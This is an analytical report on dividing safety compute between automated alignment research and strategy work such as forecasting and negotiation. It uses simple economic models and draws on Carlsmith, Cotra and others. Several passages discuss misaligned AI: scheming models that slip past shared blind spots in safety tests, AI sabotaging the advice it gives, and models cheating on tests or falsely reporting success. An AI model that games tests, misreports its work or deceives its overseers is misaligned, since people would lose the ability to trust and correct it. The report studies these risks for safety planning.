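# Dividing Safety Compute Between Automated Alignment Research and Automated Strategy Work

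## What is being divided, and why it is scarce

AI systems can now do some of the research that people used to do, including research on AI safety. Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), said in an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to rely on their models for more and more of their safety work as the models improve. This automated labor runs on computer chips, which cost money. Safety compute is the computing power that a company or funder has set aside for reducing AI risk, whether to run AI workers or to run their experiments.

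Some AI workers could study the technical problem of alignment, which is how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Others could forecast where AI is heading, work out policy, or help rival companies and governments reach agreements. Chip time used for one kind of work is unavailable for the other.

### Two separate decisions

Arguments on this subject often conflate two decisions. The first is how to divide AI labor between safety and capabilities, meaning work that makes models more powerful. The second is how to divide the safety share.

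Most of the public debate concerns the size of the share. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that by default almost all AI labor would go into building better AI, that none would in a complete stop, and that a developer could settle anywhere in between. To make a company's place on that scale visible, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that AI companies log all their workloads and publish, perhaps every two weeks, how much computing power goes to capabilities. They count work with any positive effect on capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety, though they admit that a crisp definition is hard to give. Some alignment research would probably count as capabilities work under that rule, since a model that follows instructions more faithfully is also a better product.

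Such a disclosure would reveal little about how the safety share is split. The main clue would be the short descriptions of randomly sampled projects, perhaps 30, that Dean and Larsen want companies to attach. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs*, an Alignment Forum post, suggests that how well the future goes may depend in large part on which research directions people speed up with AI labor, so the split may matter a good deal. This report is about the split and discusses the size of the share only where it affects the answer.

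### What each kind of work consists of

Automated alignment research is research by AI systems on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The simplest task is fixing known failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 retrain a model to reduce one such failure at a time, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). AI systems can also inspect models. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes in his 2025 essay *AI for AI safety* that they already help label the neurons inside models and read models' written reasoning for signs that the models are gaming their training. A more ambitious task is to invent new methods and new measures of success, which Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect agents to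 do at a later stage. Their example of such an idea is a method that people devised, weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one.

Automated strategy work is AI systems doing forecasting, risk assessment, policy and strategic analysis, and support for negotiation or coordination. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), from a research organization that studies the arrival of advanced AI, gives a fairly concrete picture of two such tasks:

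- **Forecasting.** The system takes a plain question, such as how good British AI will be in two years, and turns it into several precise questions that events will settle. It looks up how often comparable things have happened, searches for other relevant information and returns probabilities.
- **Scenario planning.** The user describes a situation and a proposed action, and the system plays the situation forward hundreds of times. Language models make the decisions of the main actors, a "game master" judges the effects, and the user gets a summary of where the outcomes diverged.

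A third task is negotiation, in which AI agents bargain on behalf of the parties. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* imagines them finding complicated bargains in minutes. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* adds that a sufficiently secure AI intermediary could handle information too sensitive for the parties to show each other. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes the use most relevant to AI risk: helping companies and nations find, and commit to, alternatives to racing.

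Strategy work includes macrostrategy, which is big-picture reasoning about which problems matter and what order to tackle them in. 80,000 Hours' *Macrostrategy research* argues that the field is valuable because people have surely not yet identified every important issue and probably rank the known ones badly.

Both alignment research and strategy work produce some results that are easy to check and some that are hard to check. In strategy work, anyone can score a forecast once it resolves, but a scenario about 2030 can't be checked until 2030. In alignment research, experts can readily check the code for an experiment but may well disagree about what the experiment implies for a more powerful model, as Bowkis and colleagues point out.

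### Three security factors and two feedback loops

A simple model from an earlier essay in Carlsmith's series helps show where each kind of work is useful. In it, a single AI developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Three "security factors" determine whether that happens. Safety progress widens the range. Risk evaluation tracks the range and the frontier, and predicts where the next step will put them. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or halt development when the next step would be unsafe.

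His analogy is an expedition into a dark cave. Parts of the cave are covered in slime that releases poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly and a weak flashlight for spotting it. They can also stand still until the lamp has melted the slime.

Alignment research mostly contributes to what Carlsmith calls safety progress. Strategy work mostly contributes to risk evaluation, through forecasting, and to capability restraint, through negotiation and policy analysis. Carlsmith also counts hardening the wider world against rogue AI as safety progress, for instance through better cybersecurity or defenses against engineered diseases. Safety compute could support that work too, but it is neither alignment research nor strategy work, so the split leaves it out.

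A commenter on Carlsmith's later essay asked whose frontier and whose range the model describes, since every developer has its own and humanity's survival depends on all of them. The complaint is fair, because the diagram includes only one developer. Carlsmith replied that he had mentioned this complication but chosen to keep the model simple. In his fuller account, which does allow for several developers, published alignment research can widen everyone's range, and shared norms or enforcement can hold back everyone's frontier.

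Carlsmith describes two feedback loops that can arise once AI systems do the research. In the AI capabilities feedback loop, more capable systems speed up capabilities research, which produces still more capable systems. In the AI safety feedback loop, people apply the AI systems they can safely use to the three security factors. Improving those factors lets people safely use more capable systems, which can improve the factors further. The safety loop has to either outpace the capabilities loop, by widening the safety range fast enough, or restrain it, by making risk evaluation and restraint good enough that developers hold off when they need to.

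Dividing safety compute is therefore largely a choice between investing in outpacing and investing in restraining. The two are linked because, as Carlsmith observes in a footnote, heavy restraint also denies safety researchers stronger AI workers, which stalls the safety loop. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith singles out automated alignment research as an especially important use of AI labor, but he thinks restraint remains extremely important even if that research succeeds.

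### Work that serves both sides

Some work fits both descriptions. In the program that Bowkis and colleagues sketch, each generation of AI agents works with human researchers to align the next. The final product is an "overall safety assessment", which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective), so the alignment program ends with a risk evaluation. Their list of hard-to-supervise tasks also includes steering the research and allocating resources between directions, which is strategy on a small scale.

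| Work | Use in alignment research | Use in strategy work | Side it counts on here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations: tests of what a model can do or is inclined to do | Show whether a method worked | Feed forecasts and decisions to pause | Alignment research |
| Safety cases: structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use | Expose gaps in the methods behind the system | Give executives and regulators something to judge | Alignment research |
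| Model organisms: models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it | Let researchers try out detection and repair | Supply evidence that a risk is real | Alignment research |
| Verification technology: tools for checking that others keep an agreement, such as monitoring built into chips | Shares methods with the monitoring of AI systems | Makes promises to slow down credible | Strategy work |

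The last column classifies work by its subject. Producing technical evidence about a particular AI system counts as alignment research, partly because it requires the same experiments and similar skills. Tools for dealing with other companies and governments count as strategy work, and so do broader judgments that draw on the technical evidence, such as estimates of the chance of a catastrophe within two years. Another rule would be defensible. Carlsmith lists evaluations, safety cases and model organisms under risk evaluation, while noting that they overlap closely with automated alignment research. Counting them as strategy work would increase strategy's share without changing how any compute is used.

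### Crunch time, and why labor is short when workers are plentiful

Cotra uses "crunch time" for the period when AI greatly speeds up AI research but systems are not yet uncontrollable. In the 80,000 Hours interview, she said it starts when AI has fully or almost fully automated research and development at the leading company. Progress that would otherwise have taken ten or twenty years might then take one or two years, or even six months. She proposes redirecting as much AI labor as possible during this period from building better AI to protecting people from it. This would not work if systems went from useful to vastly superhuman within days or weeks, because nobody would have time to redirect the labor.

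Although a company in crunch time could run an enormous number of AI workers, their labor is scarce partly because there is little time to use it. Cotra's default picture is about 12 months from automated research to uncontrollable superintelligence, though she would much rather it took ten years or more. A thousand copies of a model can try a thousand ideas at once, but they cannot speed up a line of work in which each experiment depends on the previous result. People also have to decide how far to trust the output. Cotra worries that they will either check everything and slow the work down, or stop checking and give the AI systems the power to take over.

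Safety work also needs chips, both to run copies of a model and to run alignment experiments, which often involve training or testing other models. Chips are already hard to get. Sevilla (2026) estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the units of text that models read and write, is growing much faster than supply. (This commercial "compute crunch" is unrelated to Cotra's crunch time.) According to data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by 量子位 (QbitAI) in *硅谷AI现状*, the price of a one-year rental contract for Nvidia's H100 chip rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

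Money and standing do not always secure computing power. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, Wall Street Journal, 2026) reports that Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back the researcher Noam Shazeer. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's computing allocation in favor of another project, and he left for OpenAI shortly afterwards. If one of his teams can lose computing power, a group working on forecasts or model organisms can hardly count on keeping its own. The shortage is uneven, though. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who suspect that some startups rented more than they could use.

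Competition makes safety compute scarcer, because a company that moves chips from capabilities to safety risks letting a rival catch up, and in crunch time a small delay could lose it the lead. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that if the companies' safety plans fail, the most likely reason is that the companies never redirect much labor to safety, since none of them has said what fraction it would move. She imagined a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very able people that puts perhaps 100 of them on safety. Alignment research and strategy work would have to share those 100, which might still be more safety labor than the company had before but would be small given how fast everything else was moving.

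### Who decides, and the two positions

The choice differs for developers and funders. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic can use its own models, including unreleased ones, and can decide internally to shift labor from one problem to another.

A funder has to buy access to AI models and chips. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that more than 80 percent of Open Philanthropy's grant money went to human salaries, and that within a few years most of it might instead buy use of AI models or rented chip time. But she said a company far ahead of its rivals might keep its best models to itself, or prices might rise beyond what funders can afford. A funder can protect itself against rising prices by owning chips, or shares in companies that make them, but it would still need a deal to run the latest models on those chips. Leading developers probably use less than half of all AI computing power today, according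 to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, though their share may grow a great deal within a few years. A funder may therefore find it harder to get access to the models than to the chips.

There are two main positions on how to divide safety compute. One is that technical alignment should get nearly all of the AI labor because it is the binding constraint, meaning the input where an increase would improve the outcome most per unit of cost. The other is that forecasting, strategic analysis and coordination need a substantial share early because they determine whether anyone uses alignment progress at all.

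## What it means for one kind of work to be the binding constraint

Almost everyone agrees that having a working alignment method and getting developers to use it both matter. The two positions differ on which of these an extra unit of AI labor would improve more.

Development economists have run into the same confusion. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) advise governments that cannot reform everything at once to start with the most binding constraint, the one they could relax slightly for the largest gain in welfare. This need not be the biggest distortion in the economy. A country might tax foreign borrowing heavily, yet abolishing the tax would do almost nothing for growth if businesses had few projects worth borrowing for.

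### A model with two factors

A small model makes the disagreement exact. Its numbers are assumptions chosen for illustration. Let A be the chance that a working alignment method exists in time, and let U be the chance that developers use the method if it exists. The chance of a good outcome is then

P = A × U

Suppose the chance that there is a method to use (A) is 0.8 and the chance that developers would use one (U) is 0.3, so the chance of both (P) is 0.24. Raising A by 0.1 increases P to 0.27, while raising U by 0.1 increases it to 0.32. Raising U does more because it helps in the 80 percent of cases where there is a method to use, while raising A helps only in the 30 percent where developers would use one.

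Both factors are essential, since P is zero if either one is zero, so that doesn't show which is the binding constraint. The lower value of U doesn't show that it's uptake either, because raising U may take a lot of compute. A point of U adds about 2.7 times as much to P as a point of A (0.8/0.3), so alignment work is still the better choice if a point of U takes more than about 2.7 times as much compute. Someone who thinks AI systems are good at finding alignment methods and poor at changing a government's mind could accept every number here and still give nearly all the compute to alignment.

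The general rule is that the binding constraint is alignment research if U × A′ is larger than A × U′, and strategy work if it is smaller. Here A′ is the rise in A from one more unit of compute spent on alignment, and U′ is the rise in U from one more unit spent on strategy. As compute moves toward the binding constraint, its returns fall, and at the best split the two products are equal, unless one kind of work should get all the compute.

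The closest published model uses a rule of this type. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, divides an AI lab's compute among capability research, safety research and customers, and asks whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research. The better source is the one that removes more risk of catastrophe for each unit of service that customers lose. In the baseline, the better source changes when customers' share of compute after the period of rapid progress crosses 63.5 percent. This threshold depends on assumptions such as how strongly the pace of research responds to compute. Gan treats safety research as a single activity, and so does not address how to divide it. The best division is just as sensitive to the assumptions.

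### Dividing a fixed budget

A share *a* of the safety budget goes to alignment and the remaining share *s* goes to strategy. More labor should raise A and U, but with diminishing returns. One simple way to model this is to make A proportional to *a* to the power 0.3, and U proportional to *s* to the power 0.1. One percent more alignment labor then raises A by about 0.3 percent, and one percent more strategy labor raises U by about 0.1 percent. The exponents are elasticities, and the best alignment share is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75 percent.

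The result is an instance of a standard one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) shows that when a firm minimizes its costs, each input's share of spending equals its elasticity divided by the sum of all the inputs' elasticities.

The answer does not depend on the starting levels of A and U, even though a low U made uptake more valuable in the earlier example. With these curves, a low U makes each point of uptake more valuable but also increases the compute needed to gain it, and the two effects cancel exactly. They may not cancel in practice. If uptake is low because nobody has worked on it, the first few points could take little compute, and the starting level would then matter.

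P also changes little near the best split. Under the same assumptions, an even split lowers P by about 5 percent from its maximum, giving alignment 95 percent of the compute lowers it by about 9 percent, and giving it 99 percent lowers it by 21 percent. People who accept these exponents have little reason to argue over whether alignment should get 65 or 85 percent, but good reason to object to leaving strategy with 1 percent.

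Work that other people already do can change how the safety budget should be split. Suppose they do strategy work equivalent to a third of the budget, and no alignment work. The 75 percent rule then applies to the combined total, which is 1.33 times the budget. Three quarters of that equals the whole budget, so all of it should go to alignment. If others already do alignment work instead, more of the budget should go to strategy. Strategy can therefore have a substantial role even if nearly all AI labor should go to alignment, provided that enough strategy work is happening anyway.

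Cunningham and colleagues point out that an AI company's spending shares reflect its own beliefs about what each input contributes, so those shares may not match the true exponents. A company that gives alignment 95 percent may have underrated strategy.

### When being better at a task is a reason to spend less on it

AI systems may be much more productive at one kind of work than at the other, but in the model so far this doesn't change the best way to divide compute. If they became 16 times as productive at alignment, A would rise by the same factor at every split, and the best share would still be 75 percent.

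Economists often use a more flexible formula, with a constant elasticity of substitution:

V = [α(q_a × a)^r + β(q_s × s)^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

V is an index of how good the outcome is, and not a probability. The split that makes V largest satisfies

a/s = (α/β)^σ × (q_a/q_s)^(σ − 1)

The symbols mean the following:

- *a* and *s* are the compute spent on alignment and on strategy.
- α and β are weights for how much alignment work and strategy work contribute to the outcome.
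- q_a and q_s are productivities, meaning how much useful alignment or strategy work AI systems do with one unit of compute.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of the other. Below 1 they are complements, and above 1 they are substitutes. At 0 they are useful only in fixed proportions.

When σ equals 1, the productivity term drops out and the formula reduces to the earlier case, where weights of 0.3 and 0.1 give 75 percent.

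Now suppose AI systems are 16 times as productive at alignment as at strategy, and the weights are equal. If σ is 0.5, a/s is 16 to the power −0.5, or one quarter, so alignment should get 20 percent of the compute. If σ is 2, a/s is 16, and alignment should get 94 percent.

Alignment needs only 20 percent of the compute because AI is so good at it. With 100 units of compute split evenly, AI systems do 800 units of alignment work and only 50 of strategy work. Moving 30 units of compute from alignment to strategy changes those amounts to 320 and 80, and V rises from 94 to 128. There is still four times as much alignment work as strategy work, so strategy, the scarcer kind, gets the rest of the compute. When the two kinds of work are good substitutes, neither is a bottleneck, and compute should mostly go where it produces more work.

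The same thing happens in whole economies. Ngai and Pissarides (2007), in *Structural change in a multi-sector model of growth*, show that when people cannot readily replace one good with another, workers who make consumer goods gradually move to the sector whose productivity grows most slowly. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the scarce tasks "weak links" because they keep total production finite even when the output of other tasks is unlimited. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers, which invert matrices very quickly while people must still decide which matrix to invert. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), which models how firms spread capital across tasks, finds the same reversal as here. Firms favor tasks with little data when tasks are complements, and more productive tasks when they are substitutes.

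Guessing σ wrong can lead to a split that loses much of the possible value. The table shows the value of three splits as a percentage of the best possible value, under the same assumptions (16 times the productivity and equal weights).

| True σ | Best alignment share | Value at a 20% alignment share | Value at 50% | Value at 94% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 100% | 74% | 9% |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 100% | 47% |
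| 2 | 94% | 42% | 74% | 100% |

In this example, treating complements as substitutes is the worse mistake, because it gives too little compute to the work that limits everything else. The even split never loses more than about a quarter, so someone unsure about σ has reason to avoid extreme splits, although with unequal weights the safe split would no longer be even.

It is hard to say whether alignment and strategy are complements or substitutes. They look like complements if an alignment method exists but nobody adopts it, or if a government is eager to require a method that nobody has found. They look more like substitutes if a lasting halt to AI development could make a method unnecessary, or if a method were so cheap that nobody needed persuading to use it.

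### Relaxing the assumptions

A and U are not independent. Multiplying them is still correct, because U is the chance of use given that a method exists, but it would be wrong to hold U fixed while alignment research changes the method. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* defines an alignment tax as the extra cost of making an AI system aligned. It describes alignment researcher Paul Christiano's distinction between getting developers to pay the tax, through persuasion or coordination, and reducing it through technical work. markovial and Dakara write on the Alignment Forum that with no tax there is no reason to deploy an unaligned system, while with the maximum tax alignment is functionally impossible because the aligned system loses all its performance.

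Alignment research that makes a method cheaper therefore raises both factors. If it lifts A from 0.8 to 0.9 and U from 0.30 to 0.36, P rises to 0.324, slightly more than the 0.32 from raising U alone by ten points. This is a serious argument for alignment work, because the first calculation credited all improvement in uptake to strategy work.

But better safety methods may not be enough to stop companies from racing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two profit-maximizing firms each choose how fast to develop AI, and both risk disaster once the leading system is more capable than current safety knowledge can handle. Even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI, both racing at full speed is still an equilibrium.

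Progress on one constraint can make another worse. Hausmann and colleagues give the case of a country with tariffs on both a finished good and its parts. Cutting the tariff on parts has a direct benefit, but it also makes the overprotected industry more profitable, which can leave the country worse off. A partly successful alignment method could do something similar if it made developers confident enough to build systems that the method could not handle. Because such interactions are hard to predict, Hausmann and colleagues recommend choosing reforms whose direct effects are likely to be large. That is sensible for a government with a long list of reforms, but with only two kinds of work to compare, it seems worth at least trying to estimate the interaction.

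A × U also has no term for restraint. If no alignment method exists, P is zero however careful everyone is. Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, calls the missing outcome "costly non-failure": people avoid losing control of AI but give up some of the main benefits of superintelligence. Let R be the chance that developers hold back from dangerous systems whenever they have no aligned alternative in use. The formula becomes

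P = A × U + (1 − A × U) × R

With R at 0.2 and the other values as before, P is 0.392. Raising A by ten points now adds 0.024 to P, while the same increase adds 0.064 for U and 0.076 for R. Strategy work can raise both U and R, so the case for it is stronger.

With the extra term, pessimism about alignment can also be a reason to do more strategy work. In the simple model, it is a reason to do more alignment research, because when A is low there is rarely anything to take up, and improving uptake is nearly worthless. Once restraint is included, a point of R is worth about four times as much as a point of A if A is only 0.1.

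This analysis treats costly non-failure as a full success, though people who care a great deal about the benefits of superintelligence would give it less weight. It also leaves open how much restraint safety compute can produce. Carlsmith notes that if the main obstacle to a global pause is political will and not technology, it is unclear how much AI labor will help on its own. If it helps little, restraint would be very important but not the binding constraint on safety compute, because each point gained would take too much compute. But restraint also gives alignment research more time and so raises A.

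Finally, strategy work may stop adding value beyond some amount, since a minister can read only so many briefings. The curves above don't capture this, because they flatten but never go level. Some strategy work may also add little value until it reaches a threshold. In an example from Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a country expects a 50 percent chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and perhaps 10 percent if neither rushes. Each side then has reason to rush if the other does, but may well prefer to wait if the other waits. Analysis and negotiation might achieve little unless they persuaded both sides to wait. Once both had agreed, further work would mostly help maintain the agreement.

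Such a ceiling can override the elasticity formula. If spending more than 10 percent of the budget on strategy work added nothing, alignment should get the other 90 percent, even in the example where σ is 0.5 and the formula gives alignment only 20 percent. A threshold has the opposite effect on small budgets, because a share too small to reach it is wasted.

### Evidence on diminishing returns and substitution

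Published work supports the assumption of diminishing returns better than it supports any particular exponent. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) reports that doubling computer chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration for AI, research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year. Effort has had to keep growing just to keep efficiency improving at a steady rate.

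Those figures describe how ideas get harder to find over the years. A decision about this year's budget depends more on what happens when extra workers join at the same time. Gan assumes that the pace of capability research rises with the square root of its compute, so halving the compute cuts the pace to about 71 percent of what it was.

Experiments with teams of AI agents suggest that returns can fall faster than that. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel beat a single agent on three of four tasks. On a programming contest's optimization problem, their average best score was 21 percent higher, but it improved by only 1.2 percent over the second half of the budget. On a task about training a small language model, the extra agents brought no gain. Some of the shortfall comes from duplicated effort. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes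 a run in which four agents rewrote a software library in low-level code. Within 13 minutes, two of them built the same two features, and the second copies added nothing to the best score.

Better organization can recover part of the loss. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, agents that periodically discarded their working history ended 15 percent ahead of ordinary parallel agents on the one task where the ordinary agents kept improving. The results probably carry over best to alignment tasks that, like the paper's tasks, a program can score. They provide little evidence about how fast returns fall in forecasting or negotiation, so the exponent of 0.1 for strategy remains a guess.

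The evidence on substitution is weaker still. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ between research compute and human researchers, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The estimate is based on how the ratio of compute to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. Counting raw compute gives 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. But frontier models have grown, so a realistic experiment now needs far more compute. Counting the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run gives −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean the two are almost perfect complements.

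In the example with 16 times the productivity and equal weights, alignment would get 99 percent of the compute if σ were 2.58 and 6 percent if σ were zero. Whitfill and Wu are cautious about both values of σ, partly because they had to assume that every lab spent a third as much compute on research as on training each year. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that σ is between 0 and 1 for the tasks that make up AI research, and Jones and Tonetti assume it is below 1 for tasks across the economy. That is reasonable for tasks that all go into one product. It is less obviously right for alignment and strategy, since a long enough halt in AI development could partly replace an alignment method.

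Cunningham and colleagues suggest ways to better estimate how easily labor and compute substitute for each other in AI research. A lab could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experimental compute, or more cheaply do the same with AI labor in place of people. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling both helped far more than the two separate doublings combined, the inputs would probably be complements. Someone could ask people who work on AI safety the same three questions about alignment and strategy labor. Their answers would be harder to trust, because a research manager can draw on past projects, while nobody has yet seen how extra alignment or strategy work changes the chance of a catastrophe.

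## The argument that technical alignment comes first

The case for giving alignment research nearly all of the AI labor has four premises:

1. AI will speed up capabilities research, so alignment research that stays at human speed will fall behind.
2. Strategic advice from an AI that may be misaligned is unreliable, so alignment has to come first.
3. Developers will adopt a good and cheap alignment method without much persuasion.
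4. Strategic questions can wait for AI systems that are aligned and more capable.

In the A × U model, A is the chance that a working alignment method exists in time, and U is the chance that developers use it. The first premise is a reason to think that using compute for alignment raises A a lot. The other three are reasons to think that using compute for strategy now raises U only a little, because the work would be unreliable, unnecessary or premature.

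### Keeping up with automated capabilities research

Carlsmith gives the fullest defense of the first premise. If AI systems take over the work of making AI more capable while people, who are slow and scarce, still do the work of making it safe, the people will probably run out of time. They might have enough time if alignment needed only a little work, or if developers held back for long enough, but he doesn't want to count on either.

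He therefore aims for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. This is AI that can safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Building it should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so people who could build the superintelligence unaided could also build the MVP and then get its help. People who could never align a superintelligence on their own might still be able to build the MVP.

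But AI labor may speed up capabilities research much more than alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a capabilities researcher can train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. An alignment researcher wants to know whether a powerful model will do serious harm once deployed, but can't safely deploy it to find out. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply about the powerful one. Human judgment on such questions is often systematically wrong, and AI systems that learn from it could produce a reassuring safety assessment of a dangerous model without intending to deceive.

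Researchers can reach a wrong overall assessment even when each result is correct. Suppose three tests each have a 10 percent chance of missing a scheming model. All three will miss it 0.1 percent of the time if they fail independently, but this could rise to 10 percent if they share a blind spot. Bowkis and colleagues expect more shared blind spots when AI does the research, because copies of a model have the same weights and training. They also expect the remaining errors to be the ones human reviewers are worst at catching, since developers train models to win human approval. Many current errors are still fairly easy to catch. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples.

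Carlsmith proposes automating the checkable part of alignment research first. He sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. For some research, they only need to see whether a number went up. For what he calls normal science, they rely on experiments and mathematics. For conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, they can only think and argue, and they have a poor record of settling questions that way. He counts a lot of alignment research as normal science. Experiments on models run at computer speed, which is an advantage over other sciences, and alignment experiments often need less compute than capabilities experiments. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* found that agents can already do some of the work that is scored numerically, in this case on failures that have public benchmarks.

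Researchers could then use large amounts of automated experimental work to find better ways of checking conceptual work. In one experiment Carlsmith suggests, developers keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists from other specialties then try to reproduce those results with the model's help. If they succeed, a similar technique might let alignment researchers use AI in areas where they can't judge the work directly.

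This is a good answer for experimental work. But Carlsmith accepts that a safety case for the automated researchers is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this step, and more compute for experiments would not by itself fix it.

The first premise also applies to strategy work, which will fall behind if it stays at human speed. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought imagine the events of the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to respond to Khrushchev's ultimatum. If AI compresses technological progress in this way, governments will need faster analysis about as much as alignment researchers need faster experiments.

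Carlsmith puts automated alignment research first partly because he doubts that anyone can achieve much restraint, such as a sustained global pause. He still wants as much restraint as possible, since rushing alignment research during an intelligence explosion would be very dangerous. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, similarly argues that a pause of even a few years at roughly human-level AI would help enormously but seems unlikely. Both support a large effort to automate alignment research, but neither says that it should get nearly all of the AI labor.

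### Whether strategy work needs aligned AI

If a company asks a misaligned AI whether to pause development, the AI has an obvious reason to advise against it. *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, a 2022 plan by Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, addresses this kind of problem. In it, an imaginary company called Magma tries to make its systems honest and corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct them. The systems can then safely work on Magma's other goals, such as helping governments detect and defend against unaligned AI from less cautious developers. Cotra likewise told 80,000 Hours that alignment is "sort of the foundation of everything else."

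Rob Wiblin, who interviewed her, suggested that alignment might be the worst thing to ask AI for help with, because people would be asking an AI to align itself without knowing whether it was helping or undermining them. He found it easier to see how AI could help with other problems, such as finding countermeasures to destructive new technologies, if people already had a good handle on alignment.

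Cotra disagreed that misalignment was a bigger obstacle to alignment research than to other useful work. An AI that wanted the option of threatening people with a bioweapon would have reason to do a bad job on defenses against engineered diseases. It would also have reason to undermine efforts to make people more rational and thoughtful, because they might then realize it was misaligned.

Wiblin replied that he had two groups in mind. People who think alignment is extremely hard wouldn't trust anything the AI proposed, so having AI solve alignment looks self-contradictory to them. People who think alignment is relatively easy will trust the AI, so they find it obvious that it should work on everything else. Cotra agreed that everything becomes easier for people who aren't worried about alignment. But the usual plan for using AI on safety assumes that people start out unsure whether they can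 trust it.

Cotra's argument removes one reason to prefer strategy work, that it might be safer from sabotage, but it does not show that alignment research should get more of the compute. In the elasticity formula, the best split depends on the ratio of AI's productivity at alignment to its productivity at strategy. If sabotage halves both, the split stays the same. Sabotage changes the split only if it damages one kind of work more than the other, and the direction of the change depends on whether the two are complements or substitutes.

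A better reason to favor alignment is that success makes AI advice on everything else more reliable. This supports doing enough alignment research to trust an AI with a given task, and the amount needed probably varies a lot between tasks. Carlsmith worries less about evaluating AI work on forecasting, or on chips that help monitor computing power, than about evaluating conceptual alignment research. Sabotage is harder to get away with when people can check the work well. He also suggests that AI might need less capability to be useful for coordination than for alignment research. If so, people could use weaker systems for coordination, and those are less likely to be scheming.

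Checking has limits even in forecasting, because a scheming model could forecast accurately for years and then mislead people on the one question that affected its plans. Macrostrategy is even harder to check, since Carlsmith's examples of conceptual research include futurism and some political debates. The case for alignment first is therefore fairly strong when the question is whether to hand safety research over to AI systems, but weak when it is how many chips a country will import next quarter.

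### Whether good methods spread by themselves

Few people explicitly defend the idea that developers will adopt a good alignment method without much persuasion. CeSIA, a French AI safety center, comes close when it warns that developers might not even consider a solution with too high an alignment tax. But this warning implies only that a low tax is necessary for adoption, while the premise requires it to be more or less sufficient.

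Commercial pressure gives the premise some support. Carlsmith observes that sycophancy and reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a good score, also hinder profitable automation. Companies therefore have strong reasons to fix them, and a method that did so would need little promotion. A method that removed a hidden objective from a model that behaves well in everyday use would be harder to sell, because customers would notice no difference.

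Nobody knows how much effort the necessary methods will take. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, considers how people could eventually leave both safety research and strategic decisions to AI systems. It says the extra effort needed to keep those systems trustworthy as they advance could be negligible or ten times the effort spent on capabilities. The author guesses that AI systems in good shape at the handoff would have a better than 90 percent chance of managing the risks with a fairly short lead time, such as one month. Even a month could be too long a delay for a company with a competitor two weeks behind.

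Redwood Research also expects these AI systems to reduce the danger from other developers' models, for example by publishing and promoting alignment methods. Promoting a method is a mild form of persuasion, so even this optimistic scenario includes some strategy work.

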